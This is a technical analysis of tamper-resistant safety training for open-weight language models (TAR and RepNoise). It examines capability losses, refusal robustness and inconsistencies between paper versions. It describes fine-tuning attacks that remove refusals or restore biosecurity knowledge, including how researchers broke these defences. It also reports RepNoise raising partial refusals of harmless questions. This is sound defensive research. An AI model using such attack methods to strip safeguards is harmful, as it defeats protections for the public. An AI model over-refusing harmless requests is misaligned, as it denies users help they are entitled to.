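In the conference version, the adversarial stage resists attack almost as well without Random Mapping as with it, with post-attack scores of 35.5% and 35.2%. Before any attack, though, the model trained without Random Mapping scores 47.3% on the biosecurity questions, so it keeps about half of the undefended model's accuracy above guessing. Random Mapping lowers that score to 28.1%.

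TAR's tamper-resistance loss is computed only on models that a simulated attacker has already fine-tuned, so it never directly penalises the released model for retaining biology knowledge. Random Mapping therefore has to hide that knowledge at the start.

Post-attack accuracy is also a misleading measure of protection for the model without Random Mapping, because the attacks lowered its score by 12 points on average. An attacker would do better to query the model without fine-tuning it, so the relevant accuracy is at least 47.3%.

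Even the near-tie in resistance is doubtful. In the preprint, the same comparison gave 46.9% without Random Mapping and 31.3% with it, and the team credited Random Mapping with the 15.6-point gain in resistance. In the conference paper, the difference is 0.3 points. The attacks also changed, from 28 that mostly ran for 1,000 steps to 26 that ran for 500. But the scores of the other two partial versions of TAR moved by no more than 2.2 points, so the change of attacks does not obviously explain why the score without Random Mapping fell by 11.

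### The price of a higher weight

Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 increased resistance, lowering the mean post-attack score from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also reduced general capability, lowering MMLU from 62.5% to 54.7%. MMLU fell by about 1.7 points for each point the post-attack score fell.

Tamirisa and colleagues describe the gain as nearly 10%, which doesn't match these figures. It does match the preprint's, where the post-attack score fell from 40.8% to 31.3% while MMLU fell by 7.6 points. They seem to have kept the description when the numbers changed. In the preprint, MMLU fell by 0.8 points for each point of resistance gained, half as much as in the figures above.

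In the conference version, which Tamirisa and colleagues posted in February 2025, the comparison between λ_TR weights also apparently mixes a change of weight with a change of data. The λ_TR = 4 row is for the retrained model. The λ_TR = 1 model and the two models that skip a stage were probably trained before October 2024, when the team announced that it had cleaned the retain data. Their MMLU and WMDP scores before attack are the same as in the preprint, to the decimal, and retraining would almost certainly have changed them. The preprint's comparison is better in this respect, though both its models were trained on contaminated text.

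In both versions, the λ_TR = 1 model achieved most of full TAR's resistance with less than half of its capability loss. Compared with no defence, it scored 4.8 points lower on MMLU and 30.6 points lower after attack. That is 87% of full TAR's reduction in the post-attack score for 38% of its capability loss in the conference version, against 76% for 39% in the preprint. Compared with RMU, the λ_TR = 1 model scored 3.3 points lower on MMLU. Its post-attack WMDP score was 17 points lower than RMU's in the preprint (40.8% against 57.7%) and 25 points lower in the conference version (39.9% against 64.9%). On these averages, the lower weight offered a far better trade-off between resistance and capability than full TAR.

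An average can hide whether the higher weight stops particular attacks, though. In the preprint, nearly all attacks on full TAR left its accuracy close to guessing, but attacks that train small add-on matrices instead of the full weights broke it. If each attack either fails completely, at 25%, or succeeds completely, at 70.5%, a 4.7-point change in the mean of 26 attacks amounts to fewer than three attacks switching from success to failure. That might justify losing 7.8 points of MMLU if no other attacks worked, but Qi and colleagues broke the λ_TR = 4 model with repeated runs of the original attacks.

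TAR's optimiser may explain part of the capability loss. It is a variant of AdamW and divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Quadrupling λ_TR therefore mainly changes the direction of the updates rather than their size, because the retain loss's share of the total weighting drops from a half to a fifth. The extra capability loss at λ_TR = 4 may come from weaker repair as much as from stronger scrambling. If so, more retain-set training at the end might recover some of the capability, provided that tamper resistance survived it.

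### Why two settings do not make a curve

The published results cover only two values of the weight, so they don't show how capability falls between them. If the MMLU score falls in a straight line as the weight rises, a model with λ_TR = 2 would score 59.9%. If it falls by the same amount with each doubling of the weight, the model would score 58.6%. The score could also stay at 62.5% until the weight reaches 3 and then drop sharply. A developer would choose a different setting in each case.

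The ablations also report capability only on MMLU. In Qi and colleagues' tests, a λ_TR = 4 model that still scored 55% on MMLU had almost lost the ability to write out arithmetic solutions. The λ_TR = 1 model may have lost that ability too, but it has not been tested on written answers, so the 4.8-point drop may badly understate the loss a user would notice.

A lower weight doesn't always come with a smaller capability loss. For chemical security, the conference version used a weight of 3, where the preprint had reported 4 for all three subjects, but the MMLU loss rose from 10.3 to 11.7 points. The team had also cleaned the data and dropped the simulated attackers with the lowest learning rate, and either change could have offset the effect of the lower weight. Other settings clearly matter, since Hossain and colleagues cut the MMLU-Pro loss from another implementation of TAR from 13 points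 to 7 by tuning its settings.

### Stronger simulated attacks, with no capability scores

Besides changing the weight, Tamirisa and colleagues found that they could strengthen TAR with longer simulated attacks, comparing lengths from 8 to 64 steps. They tested each version by fine-tuning it on unseen biology text for 1,000 steps, but published only the attacker's loss. Without MMLU scores, we don't know how much general capability is lost with longer simulated attacks. They didn't publish WMDP scores for these tests either, and they caution that a falling loss does not always mean the hazardous knowledge has returned.

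TAR's gradient shortcut gives some reason to expect capability loss. It assumes that any change to the starting weights survives the whole attack. In the toy case where each step removes 5% of the change, 66% remains after 8 steps and only 4% after 64. Longer attacks make the approximation worse, so training may move the weights further than necessary, but it might instead learn to make fewer changes that last longer.

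There is also no MMLU score for the model trained without the simulated attacker that begins with harmless text and switches to biology. In the preprint, adding this attacker lowered the mean post-attack score from 50.2% to 31.3%, and the score on that particular kind of attack from 63.9% to 24.7%. The mean improvement of 18.9 points is twice what the preprint reported for raising λ_TR from 1 to 4. If choosing better attackers reduces capability only slightly, it would be a much better way to increase resistance than raising the weight, but this can't be checked without the missing score.

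### Equal weights, unequal losses

The biosecurity and cybersecurity runs both used λ_TR = 4, but in the conference version they lost 12.6 and 7.5 points respectively. If the training process did the same damage whatever its target, runs with equal weights should lose about the same amount. The difference therefore looks like evidence that the target matters, as it would if the loss were collateral damage.

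The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same λ_TR can put different amounts of pressure on the model in different domains. λ_TR multiplies a gradient whose size depends on the text. The biosecurity forget set is largely ordinary biology, written in prose similar to that of many other subjects. For cybersecurity, the team collected about 18,000 write-ups from hacking contests, in which players explain how they solved a puzzle. Much of that text is presumably code, commands and jargon, which may be easier to separate from the rest of what the model knows.

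Both runs also used the same retain set, half of which is biology. In the biosecurity run, the model must become unsure about cells while staying fluent on neighbouring biology, so the two losses are likely to conflict. In the cybersecurity run, the retain text is far from the target. The conflict comes from overlap with the target, but a different choice of data might reduce it, so neither cause fully accounts for it.

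The simulated attackers also differed in the conference version, where two of the six cybersecurity attackers trained only on retain-set text and none of the biosecurity attackers did. The preprint's cybersecurity run had no such attackers, and its loss was 12.4 points, the same as for biosecurity. The gap between the two subjects appeared only after the team had changed the attackers and cleaned the data. A real difference between the subjects should have appeared in both versions, unless the contaminated data masked it.

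### The recovery in economics

The team also tested the defended model by fine-tuning it on economics texts, which have almost nothing to do with dangerous biology. In the conference version, the model's score on MMLU's high-school economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7% after this training, or roughly 30 more right answers out of about 630. The training was gentle, with a learning rate one tenth of the lowest that the simulated attackers used in the biosecurity run.

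This shows that the model could still get better at economics after TAR. If TAR had left it unable to learn from text in general, 800 gentle fine-tuning steps should have achieved little. The preprint's biosecurity model started three points lower and finished within half a point of the later result, as one would expect if fine-tuning restored an ability that the two versions of TAR had suppressed to different degrees.

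The conference version still lacks an economics score for the undefended model, which is needed to tell whether the fine-tuning restored lost knowledge or added new knowledge. If the undefended model scores 60%, TAR did no harm to economics, and the whole gain is knowledge from the new texts. If it scores 70% and the same fine-tuning leaves it there, TAR lowered the score by about ten points and the economics texts restored half of them.

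A score in another subject, such as law, would also have helped explain the improvement in economics. If law answers had improved too, the texts had probably restored something general, such as the ability to handle multiple-choice questions. An improvement only in economics would more likely have come from knowledge.

The economics result doesn't show that general capability can always be separated from hazardous knowledge. The preprint's model regained no biosecurity knowledge at the low learning rate, but Qi and colleagues restored much of it by training on retain-set text at a higher rate. A user who trained more aggressively to gain more than a few points of improvement might restore both.

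### The comparison with image classifiers

Tamirisa and colleagues liken the trade-off between tamper resistance and capability to a well-known one in image recognition. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Developers can train the classifier on altered photographs to resist such changes, but it then tends to make more mistakes on unaltered ones.

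Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this trade-off exists in a fairly simple setting. They argue that robust classifiers learn to rely on different image features than standard classifiers do. As a hypothetical example of how this can reduce accuracy, suppose one clue that is hard to alter identifies the object correctly 95% of the time, and hundreds of faint clues together do so 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every faint clue by a tiny amount can make them all indicate the wrong object. A classifier that ignores the faint clues is safe from this attack, but no improvement in training can raise its accuracy above 95%.

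If TAR's loss were of this kind, it would be unavoidable. Answering ordinary questions would have to require some ability that an attacker also needs to recover biosecurity knowledge. The ability to learn from new text is a natural candidate, but the economics experiment suggests that a TAR model keeps much of it.

The two problems also differ in structure. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

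robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary between two labels for an attacker to push them across. Both errors concern the same task. A defender of an image classifier wants correct labels with and without an attack, and gives up some accuracy in one case to gain some in the other.

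TAR's defender wants the model to get biosecurity questions wrong after an attack while still answering economics questions correctly before it. The proof for image classifiers doesn't show that lasting ignorance of one subject requires ignorance of another. For image classifiers, boundary error also can't be negative, because an attacker can always leave the picture unchanged. TAR's scores don't follow that rule because they average over attacks instead of taking the most effective one, so the model without Random Mapping could seem safer after attack than before.

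Evidence from existing image classifiers is no more directly applicable to TAR. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 of them and finds that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool, but this is a pattern across different models. TAR's ablations compare versions of one model, so they are better suited to measuring how much general capability a defence removes.

Later work disagrees on how far the trade-off is inevitable, even for images. According to *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021), some researchers trace it to the data itself, which would make it unavoidable for any classifier. Others blame badly configured training or models that are too simple to be both accurate and robust, and several teams found that additional unlabelled images reduce the trade-off. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) proves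 a limit on the accuracy that certain randomized classifiers lose under attack, but treats the general question as open.

The comparison is therefore a reason to expect tamper resistance to cause some capability loss, but it doesn't show how large the loss will be or that TAR's 12.6-point loss is unavoidable. The replies about images suggest trying better configuration and more data. Better configuration has already helped TAR, as the activation penalty shows. The nearest equivalent of extra images is broader retain data, which the ablations do not test. The ablations also all use the same eight-billion-parameter model, so whether a larger model could resist attack with a smaller loss remains open.

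## TAR for refusing harmful requests: conversation scores and an outside test

TAR can also protect a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Tamirisa and colleagues trained one model this way, and its MT-Bench conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. In 2026 Hossain and colleagues tested a released TAR model, most likely the same one, on the harder exam MMLU-Pro. It scored 18%, while the undefended model scored about 45%. A refusal defence doesn't try to remove any knowledge, so overlap between general knowledge and targeted knowledge can't easily explain a loss this large.

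### From entropy to preferences

Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most harmful requests, so its refusal training serves as the initial safeguard. TAR is meant to make that safeguard last through further fine-tuning. The simulated attackers fine-tune the model for 64 steps on bad answers from a public dataset of paired preferred and rejected chatbot answers, released by the AI company Anthropic.

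Entropy would be a poor goal here, because a model that is unsure of every word after an attack writes nonsense instead of a refusal. Tamirisa and colleagues replace it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard loss for training on pairs of better and worse answers. Take a harmful request x, a refusal r and an answer c that complies. In its standard form, the loss is

L_TR = −log σ( β · [ log( p_θ′(r|x) / p_ref(r|x) ) − log( p_θ′(c|x) / p_ref(c|x) ) ] ).

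Here p_θ′ is the probability that the attacked model gives to an answer, and p_ref is the probability that the original model gives to it. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The loss is low when the attacked model favours the refusal over the complying answer by a wider margin than the original model did.

This goal is less disruptive than maximum entropy, because the refusal model only has to rank one answer above another, and a refusal is fluent English.

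But the loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. If training made the refusal ten times less likely and the complying answer a thousand times less likely, the loss would fall as much as if the refusal had become a hundred times more likely and the complying answer had not changed. DPO can therefore reward changes that make all of the model's writing worse. Only the retain loss guards against this, and in the refusal run it uses just one dataset, the chat instructions in Magpie-Align.

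By the end of training, the attacked model preferred the refusal in almost every pair throughout the simulated attack. This is only limited evidence that the model would refuse harmful requests, because each comparison involves two answers written in advance. A model can rank a refusal above one particular harmful answer and still write a different harmful answer.

### The refusal run and its repair

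The refusal run differed from the biosecurity run in nearly every setting:

| Setting | Biosecurity | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Initial safeguard | Random Mapping | Existing refusal training |
| Tamper-resistance loss | Negative entropy | DPO |
| λ_TR | 4 | 0.1 |
| Outer steps | 750 | 100 |
| Learning rate of the outer steps | 0.00002 | 0.00006 |
| Simulated attackers | 6 | 3 |
| Retain set | Biology passages and chat instructions | Chat instructions |
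| Extra training afterwards | None reported | 100 steps on chat instructions |

The loss weights of 0.1 and 4 can't be compared directly because the two losses have different scales. The number of steps and the learning rate are a better guide, since the learning rate largely determines the size of each update in TAR's optimiser. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives 0.006 for the refusal run and 0.015 for the biosecurity run. By this rough measure, the refusal run could move the model's weights at most two fifths as far as the biosecurity run.

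The adversarial stage still harmed ordinary capabilities enough that the team then fine-tuned the model for another 100 steps on Magpie-Align to improve them. They published no scores from before this extra fine-tuning, so the drop on MT-Bench is the loss that remained afterwards, and the adversarial stage may have caused a larger one.

The choice of repair data also matters. Magpie-Align is close to what MT-Bench tests, so training on it could plausibly restore the model's conversational ability more than its ability to answer exam questions.

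### A small gain after attack and a loss before it

The team measured safety with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). They recorded the attack success rate, the share of these test cases in which the model complies, before and after five fine-tuning attacks. Each attack made ten passes over 541 chats in which an assistant follows harmful instructions. This took about 170 or 340 steps, depending on the batch size, well beyond the 64 steps used in training.

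The table includes two rival defences. Representation rerouting pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their original directions, and R2D2 trains a model against automatically generated jailbreaks.

| Model | Built on | MT-Bench | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
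| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |
| Representation rerouting | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| R2D2 | Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 25.0% | 78.3% |

TAR lowered attack success after fine-tuning by 8.6 points. This is a much weaker result than for biosecurity, where TAR kept the mean score after attack within about ten points of guessing. After fine-tuning, the refusal model still complied in nearly two thirds of the test cases. The average covers only five attacks, so a fall from 72.5% to about 30% in the success rate of one attack would account for the whole improvement. The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its tables, with attack success of 61.7% after fine-tuning and a drop of 1.7 on MT-Bench.

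Before any fine-tuning, the defended model was less safe than the undefended one, with an attack success rate of 31.4% compared with 14.7%. This increase of 16.7 points is nearly double the reduction that TAR achieved after the fine-tuning attack. Someone who only types jailbreaks into the model would therefore succeed more often against the TAR version.

This could be because the DPO loss, like the entropy loss, doesn't directly reward safe behaviour before an attack. The repair may also have weakened the refusals, as fine-tuning on harmless data can do. Tamirisa and colleagues say they did not prioritise lowering attack success before fine-tuning, and they suggest combining TAR with a strong initial safeguard such as representation rerouting.

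### Were capabilities "largely preserved"?

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the MT-Bench score drops to 6.3, but point out that this is still higher than the scores of some fairly capable open-weight models. They conclude that benign capabilities are "largely preserved" and leave a fuller study of the effect on capabilities to future work.

The score does show that the model can hold a conversation, since a model that wrote gibberish would score close to 1. The same team graded the defended and undefended models, so a change of judge is unlikely to explain the 1.8-point drop.

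But comparing TAR's score with those of R2D2 and RepNoise doesn't show how much its model lost, because both of those defences started from older models. R2D2 used Zephyr-7B, and RepNoise, which scored 6.2, used Llama-2-7B. TAR started from a stronger model, Llama-3, and lowered its score to about the same level. Representation rerouting lowered the same model's score by only 0.1 points, though it gave no protection against fine-tuning.

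A model whose MT-Bench score drops this much can also have lost far more of its other abilities. The later biosecurity model lost less on MT-Bench than the refusal model did, yet Qi and colleagues found that it could hardly do school arithmetic. Tamirisa and colleagues report no exam, arithmetic or programming scores for the refusal model, and MT-Bench alone isn't enough to show that most of its capabilities survived.

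### The outside test

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each released by the developers of its defence, on MMLU-Pro before attacking them. The prompt contained five worked examples and asked for written reasoning followed by the letter of the chosen answer.

The TAR model scored about 18%, against about 45% for the undefended model. Guessing would score roughly 10%, so the TAR model kept less than a quarter of the undefended model's above-chance accuracy. An earlier version of the paper reported that the other four defended models all scored at least 40%, so modifying a model does not by itself cause a low score on this test.

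TAR made the model somewhat harder to misuse. Hossain and colleagues scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Under the most damaging attack, the undefended model scored 0.88 and the TAR model scored 0.12 lower.

Some of this reduction may reflect weaker capability, since a damaged model gives vaguer and less convincing answers. The team found a similar effect in small models, which looked more resistant than large ones mainly because their harmful answers were worse. But TAR's refusal rate was also higher. After malicious tampering, the defended model refused 38% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

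### Which TAR model was it?

Tamirisa and colleagues released more than one TAR model. Their code repository offers the biosecurity model, and Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, lists a separate refusal model on its page *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-TAR-Refusal*. *TamperBench* calls its model only "Llama-3-8B-TAR".

The appendix seems to point to the biosecurity model, because it describes the low MMLU-Pro score as consistent with Tamirisa and colleagues' finding that TAR reduces MMLU from 67.3% to 54.7%, which is their biosecurity result.

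However, judging from the rest of the paper, the tested model was most likely the refusal model. Hossain and colleagues say that they evaluate defences meant to make models refuse harmful requests, and they list the absence of defences based on ignorance as a limitation. They checked their own trained copy of TAR with the five attacks from the refusal experiment. The higher refusal rate after tampering also fits a model trained to keep refusing, although garbled answers might sometimes count as refusals.

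If so, the appendix compares one TAR model with another that had a different target, a different loss and a much longer training run. In both results, TAR reduces exam scores, but neither result can confirm the size of the other's drop. If Hossain and colleagues tested the biosecurity model instead, their result should be read alongside Qi and colleagues' evidence that this model collapses on written work, and MT-Bench is the only capability score for the refusal model.

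### Missing letters and wrong answers

The TAR model's MMLU-Pro score is low partly because the model left out the answer letter in 22% of its responses, which the undefended model never did. Hossain and colleagues therefore had another language model regrade the responses. This grader was given the question, the options and the full response, so it could give credit for a correct option written out in words.

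Regrading raised the score only from 18% to 24%, a gain of 6 points, but the main text attributes 8 points of the drop to format. The 8 is probably left over from an earlier version of the paper, which gave the score before regrading as 16%.

The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. Whichever starting score is right, the regraded model is still 21 points below the undefended one, so wrong answers account for roughly three quarters of the drop. The regraded score is also imprecise. The earlier version, which already reported the 24%, used only 140 questions, so sampling error alone is nearly four points.

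The responses that did contain a letter support the same conclusion. They made up 78% of the total, and the program could mark only these responses correct, so between 21% and 23% of them were correct. That is about half the undefended model's accuracy, even though format was not a problem in these responses. Even with regrading, the model kept only about 40% of the undefended model's above-chance accuracy.

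Regrading doesn't show why the answers were wrong. The model had to reason in writing before choosing, so it may have known the relevant facts but made mistakes in its reasoning. Taking its answer directly from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, as evaluators usually do for MMLU, would help distinguish faulty reasoning from lost knowledge. Scores for each of the exam's 14 subjects would also help, because losing particular facts should affect some subjects more than others.

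### What a refusal defence could damage

If this was the refusal model, the wrong answers are evidence of optimisation damage. The defence should change only how the model responds to harmful requests and leave its knowledge of chemistry or law intact, so overlapping knowledge can't easily explain 21 points of wrong answers across a general exam.

Some of the loss could be a side effect of making harmful compliance harder to learn. Following a harmful instruction requires much the same skill as following a harmless one, so the defence might weaken instruction-following in general. This would explain the missing letters better than the wrong answers.

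The chat data may also have caused part of the loss. The refusal model was trained on Magpie-Align for 100 outer steps and another 100 during the repair. In Hossain and colleagues' control for the defence CTRL, ordinary training on harmless chat data alone made MMLU-Pro scores collapse. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Magpie-Align for the same 200 steps, without the simulated attacks, would show whether something similar happened here, but neither team reports such a control.

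### Conversation scores and exam scores

The refusal model's capability loss looks milder on MT-Bench, the conversation test, than on MMLU-Pro. Its MT-Bench score of 6.3 suggests a usable assistant, even though it answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro's exam questions correctly. These results are compatible because MT-Bench tests little expert knowledge.

The order was reversed for another TAR model, listed by LLM GAT, a project that publishes test results for models with dangerous knowledge removed. Its MMLU score fell from 64% to 54%, while its MT-Bench score fell from 7.8 to 1.2, barely above the lowest possible score. Testing only MMLU would have missed the collapse in conversation.

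A model's scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro can also diverge, even though both exams are multiple-choice, because MMLU-Pro's harder questions, extra options and written answers each give the model another way to fail. Wang and Bagci found that damage first affects tasks a model could barely do before, which is another reason to expect larger losses on MMLU-Pro.

That may partly explain why TAR's loss looks so much worse in *TamperBench* than in the original paper, where the biosecurity model kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU. But the two results probably come from different models as well as different exams. Testing the refusal model on MMLU, or the biosecurity model on MMLU-Pro, would show how much of the difference is due to the exam.

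## Representation noising: a small reported loss and contested resistance

RepNoise, like TAR's refusal training, aims to stop an attacker from fine-tuning a chat model into answering harmful questions. Its reported capability loss is much smaller. Rosati and colleagues found that the defence lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's scores on five general multiple-choice tests by about one point on average. However, they measured capability at only one setting of the defence. Qi and colleagues later broke the released model by repeating the original attacks with the training examples shuffled.

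### Three terms in one loss

RepNoise trains on pairs of answers to the same harmful question, one harmful and one safe. It does not simulate attacks, and a full run took less than two hours on four graphics processors. In the form that the team's pseudocode uses, training lowers

L = ℓ_stability + β · ℓ_noise − α · log ℓ_ascent.

- ℓ_stability is the ordinary language-model loss on the safe answers. Keeping it low preserves the model's performance on harmless text.
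- ℓ_ascent is the same loss on the harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises it, which makes those answers improbable.
- ℓ_noise measures how far the model's activations on harmful answers are from Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers drawn from a bell curve.
- α and β set the weights of the ascent and noise terms. In the main experiments they are 1 and 0.001.

The paper's main equation weights the noise term by α and the ascent term by β, but its pseudocode swaps them. The pseudocode is probably right, since Rosati and colleagues describe β as the weight on noising in their sensitivity tests, and Qi and colleagues, who checked their reimplementation with the RepNoise team, assign the weights the same way.

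The noise term is there because raising the loss on harmful answers may change the model only superficially. When the team trained a model without the noise term, its weights changed most in the last layers. The earlier layers could still represent harmful text, so an attacker had little to repair. The theoretical argument uses mutual information, I, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. If X is the input, Z the activations and Y the output, then

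I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z).

The output can't depend on the input more than the activations do. If the activations were pure noise regardless of the harmful text, the mutual information between the two, I(X; Z), would be zero, and the model could not use the text to predict what comes next.

Measuring the distance to noise directly would require the full distribution of the activations, which the team can only sample. They therefore use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples. In its standard form,

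MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(n, n′)] − 2 E[k(a, n)],

where a and a′ are activations, n and n′ are samples of noise, and k is a similarity score that is high for nearby points and low for distant ones. MMD is zero when the activations are, on average, as similar to the noise as they are to each other. RepNoise calculates it in every layer and takes the mean.

This substitution weakens the theoretical argument because MMD compares the whole pool of activations with the noise, not the activations for each input. A model's activations could have the same overall distribution as the noise while still differing for each harmful text. MMD would then be zero even though the activations carried plenty of information.

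The two answers in a pair follow the same question, which the model must still represent correctly to refuse. RepNoise therefore masks the tokens the pair has in common, so that the noise and ascent terms act only on the tokens that differ. Without the mask, those terms would disrupt the model's representation of the question, which the stability term is meant to preserve.

### The ascent term and its counterweight

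Rosati and colleagues expect the ascent term to damage language modelling in general. A harmful answer about picking pockets is mostly ordinary English, so a model can make it improbable by getting worse at English. The stability term penalises this, because a model that is worse at English also predicts the safe answers less well.

The logarithm also limits the ascent term. The team added it because the term could otherwise grow large enough to dominate training. Tamirisa and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to maximise the attacker's loss in TAR. By the chain rule, the gradient of log ℓ is the gradient of ℓ divided by ℓ, so when the loss on harmful answers reaches 10, the push to raise it further is a tenth as strong as it would be without the logarithm.

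Some indirect evidence suggests that the stability term works. An automatic classifier scored the model's harmfulness on a scale up to 1. Before any attack, training with gradient ascent alone raised this score from 0.05 to 0.24, while training that included the stability term left it at 0.05. But Rosati and colleagues published no capability scores for either version, so it is unknown how much capability loss the stability term prevents.

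The stability term uses only refusals and other safe answers to harmful questions, with no exam questions, code or encyclopedia text. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote these answers, which may help to explain the small loss. The model already predicts its own answers well, so the stability term has little effect until another term disturbs the model. TAR's retain data covered more subjects, yet TAR lost far more on general tests.

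A lighter training run doesn't seem to explain the difference. RepNoise trains once on 10,000 pairs in batches of eight, which takes 1,250 steps. The learning rate peaks at 0.00002 and averages about half that. Multiplying the number of steps by the average learning rate gives 0.0125, close to the 0.015 for TAR's biosecurity run. By this rough measure, RepNoise could have moved the weights almost as far.

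### About one point on multiple-choice tests

The table converts the published proportions to percentages and adds retention above chance.

| Test | What the model has to do | Undefended | RepNoise | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions | 46 | 45 | 95% |
| HellaSwag | Pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene | 58 | 57 | 97% |
| Winogrande | Decide which of two things a word refers to | 66 | 66 | 100% |
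| ARC-Easy | Answer school science questions | 74 | 72 | 96% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 38 | 37 | Not calculated; guessing score varies |

Two further tests measured moral judgement and social stereotypes. One score rose by a point and the other fell by the same amount. Rosati and colleagues conclude that RepNoise does not degrade capability.

There was probably a small loss, since four of the five general scores fell and none rose. The scores are rounded, so the fall from 0.46 to 0.45 on MMLU could be anything from almost nothing to almost two points. Retention of above-chance accuracy could therefore be as low as 91%. Even then, the loss would be far below the 30% that TAR's biosecurity model lost. It is about the same as the loss from RMU, an ordinary knowledge-removal method.

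### Written answers and unnecessary refusals

None of these tests requires the model to write anything, which is a serious gap because TAR's biosecurity model lost far more on written answers than on MMLU. Rosati and colleagues published no scores for arithmetic, programming or open conversation.

They did test one kind of writing in their trainability experiments, asking the model to turn ordinary sentences, such as a description of a restaurant, into structured data. They scored the output by word overlap with a correct answer. Before any further training, the defended model scored between 0.08 and 0.25 on five such tasks, and the undefended model between 0.06 and 0.23. RepNoise did not lower any of the five scores. But the team chose these tasks because the original model was poor at them, so the model had little ability to lose.

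After fine-tuning on the tasks, the two models scored within 0.01 of each other, and as high as 0.83. A model that had lost its general command of language would probably not have learned the tasks so easily. These scores are better evidence of intact writing ability than the scores before fine-tuning, although fine-tuning could also have repaired some damage.

The loss was larger on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a request for the definition of a bomb. The undefended model fully answered 88.1% of them and the RepNoise model 71.4%. Outright refusals rose only from 8.0% to 11.3%. Partial refusals, in which the model gave some of the answer along with an objection, rose from 4.0% to 17.3% and made up most of the difference. The published percentages can't come from all 250 questions the paper describes, so the team must have left some answers out of the count.

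This is a loss of helpfulness more than of knowledge, and general exams can't detect it. The stability data are a plausible cause. The model was trained on 10,000 harmful questions with safe answers and no harmless questions, which may have made it more likely to object. Adding a few thousand ordinary questions with direct answers might have prevented the change.

### No curve of capability against strength

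Rosati and colleagues did not measure capability at different strengths of RepNoise. Their appendices cover many other versions of the defence but give only harmfulness scores. The table shows results after an attack with 10,000 examples at the highest of their three standard learning rates. The undefended model scores 0.73 after this attack.

| Version of RepNoise | Harmfulness after attack |
|---|---|
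| Main setting | 0.12 |
| β = 0.0001 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.38 |
| β = 4 | 0.65 |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.74 |
| Two passes through the data | 0.78 |
| No noise term | 0.71 |
| No ascent term | 0.74 |
| No masking | 0.74 |

The last three versions appear from their labels to include the component, but the captions and discussion make clear that the team had removed it.

Resistance is highest when β is 0.001 and much lower at a tenth or ten times that value. Doubling the learning rate or the number of passes also removes the resistance. A developer therefore can't strengthen RepNoise by raising one setting, the way Tamirisa and colleagues strengthened TAR by raising λ_TR. The main setting came from a search over as many as 630 combinations, and the capability table covers only the selected combination.

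The random seed matters as much as any of these changes. With the main settings and two other seeds, the defended model scored 0.75 and 0.77 after the same attack. The version without the noise term scored 0.71, so its failure could have been due to the seed. The evidence that the ascent term matters is somewhat better. Without it, the model scored 0.77 even after the weakest attack, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model and 0.08 for the full defence.

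In another experiment, the team prevented RepNoise from changing some of the model's 32 layers. Freezing roughly the last third had little effect on the defence, but freezing the first ten removed it entirely. Those early layers process all text, so changing them might be expected to reduce general capability. General capability scores for the model with its middle or late layers frozen would have shown whether the small loss in the full version comes from the early-layer changes required for resistance or from later changes that a developer could avoid.

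The team also applied RepNoise to Llama-2-13B-Chat and to four Qwen chat models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. Harmfulness after attack was at most 0.12 in all of them. These runs used a learning rate of 0.001, fifty times that used for Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the capability loss may have been larger. Some of the lowest harmfulness scores came from models that wrote incoherent text during the attack. One Qwen model refused fluently at the start but was writing muddled sentences about corn after 500 steps.

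RepNoise was much less effective on the plain Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. It reduced harmfulness from 0.58 to 0.08 before the attack, but an attack with 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate raised the score to 0.73, compared with 0.74 without the defence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested other defences under the same conditions as one another and likewise found that effectiveness depends on the model's architecture and prior safety training. A result for one chat model is therefore a poor guide to resistance or capability loss in another.

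### The MT-Bench comparison uses two base models

RepNoise seems to reduce general capability much more in the comparison by Tamirisa and colleagues. Their RepNoise model scores 6.2 on MT-Bench, 1.9 points below an undefended model's 8.1. Their TAR refusal model lost slightly less, at 1.8 points.

But the MT-Bench score of 8.1 is for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and RepNoise started from the older Llama-2-7B, which was far weaker even without a defence. Undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 46% on MMLU in Rosati and colleagues' tests, and undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 65.7% in Qi and colleagues'. Differences in procedure may explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it. An undefended Llama-2 model would presumably also have scored well below 8.1 on MT-Bench.

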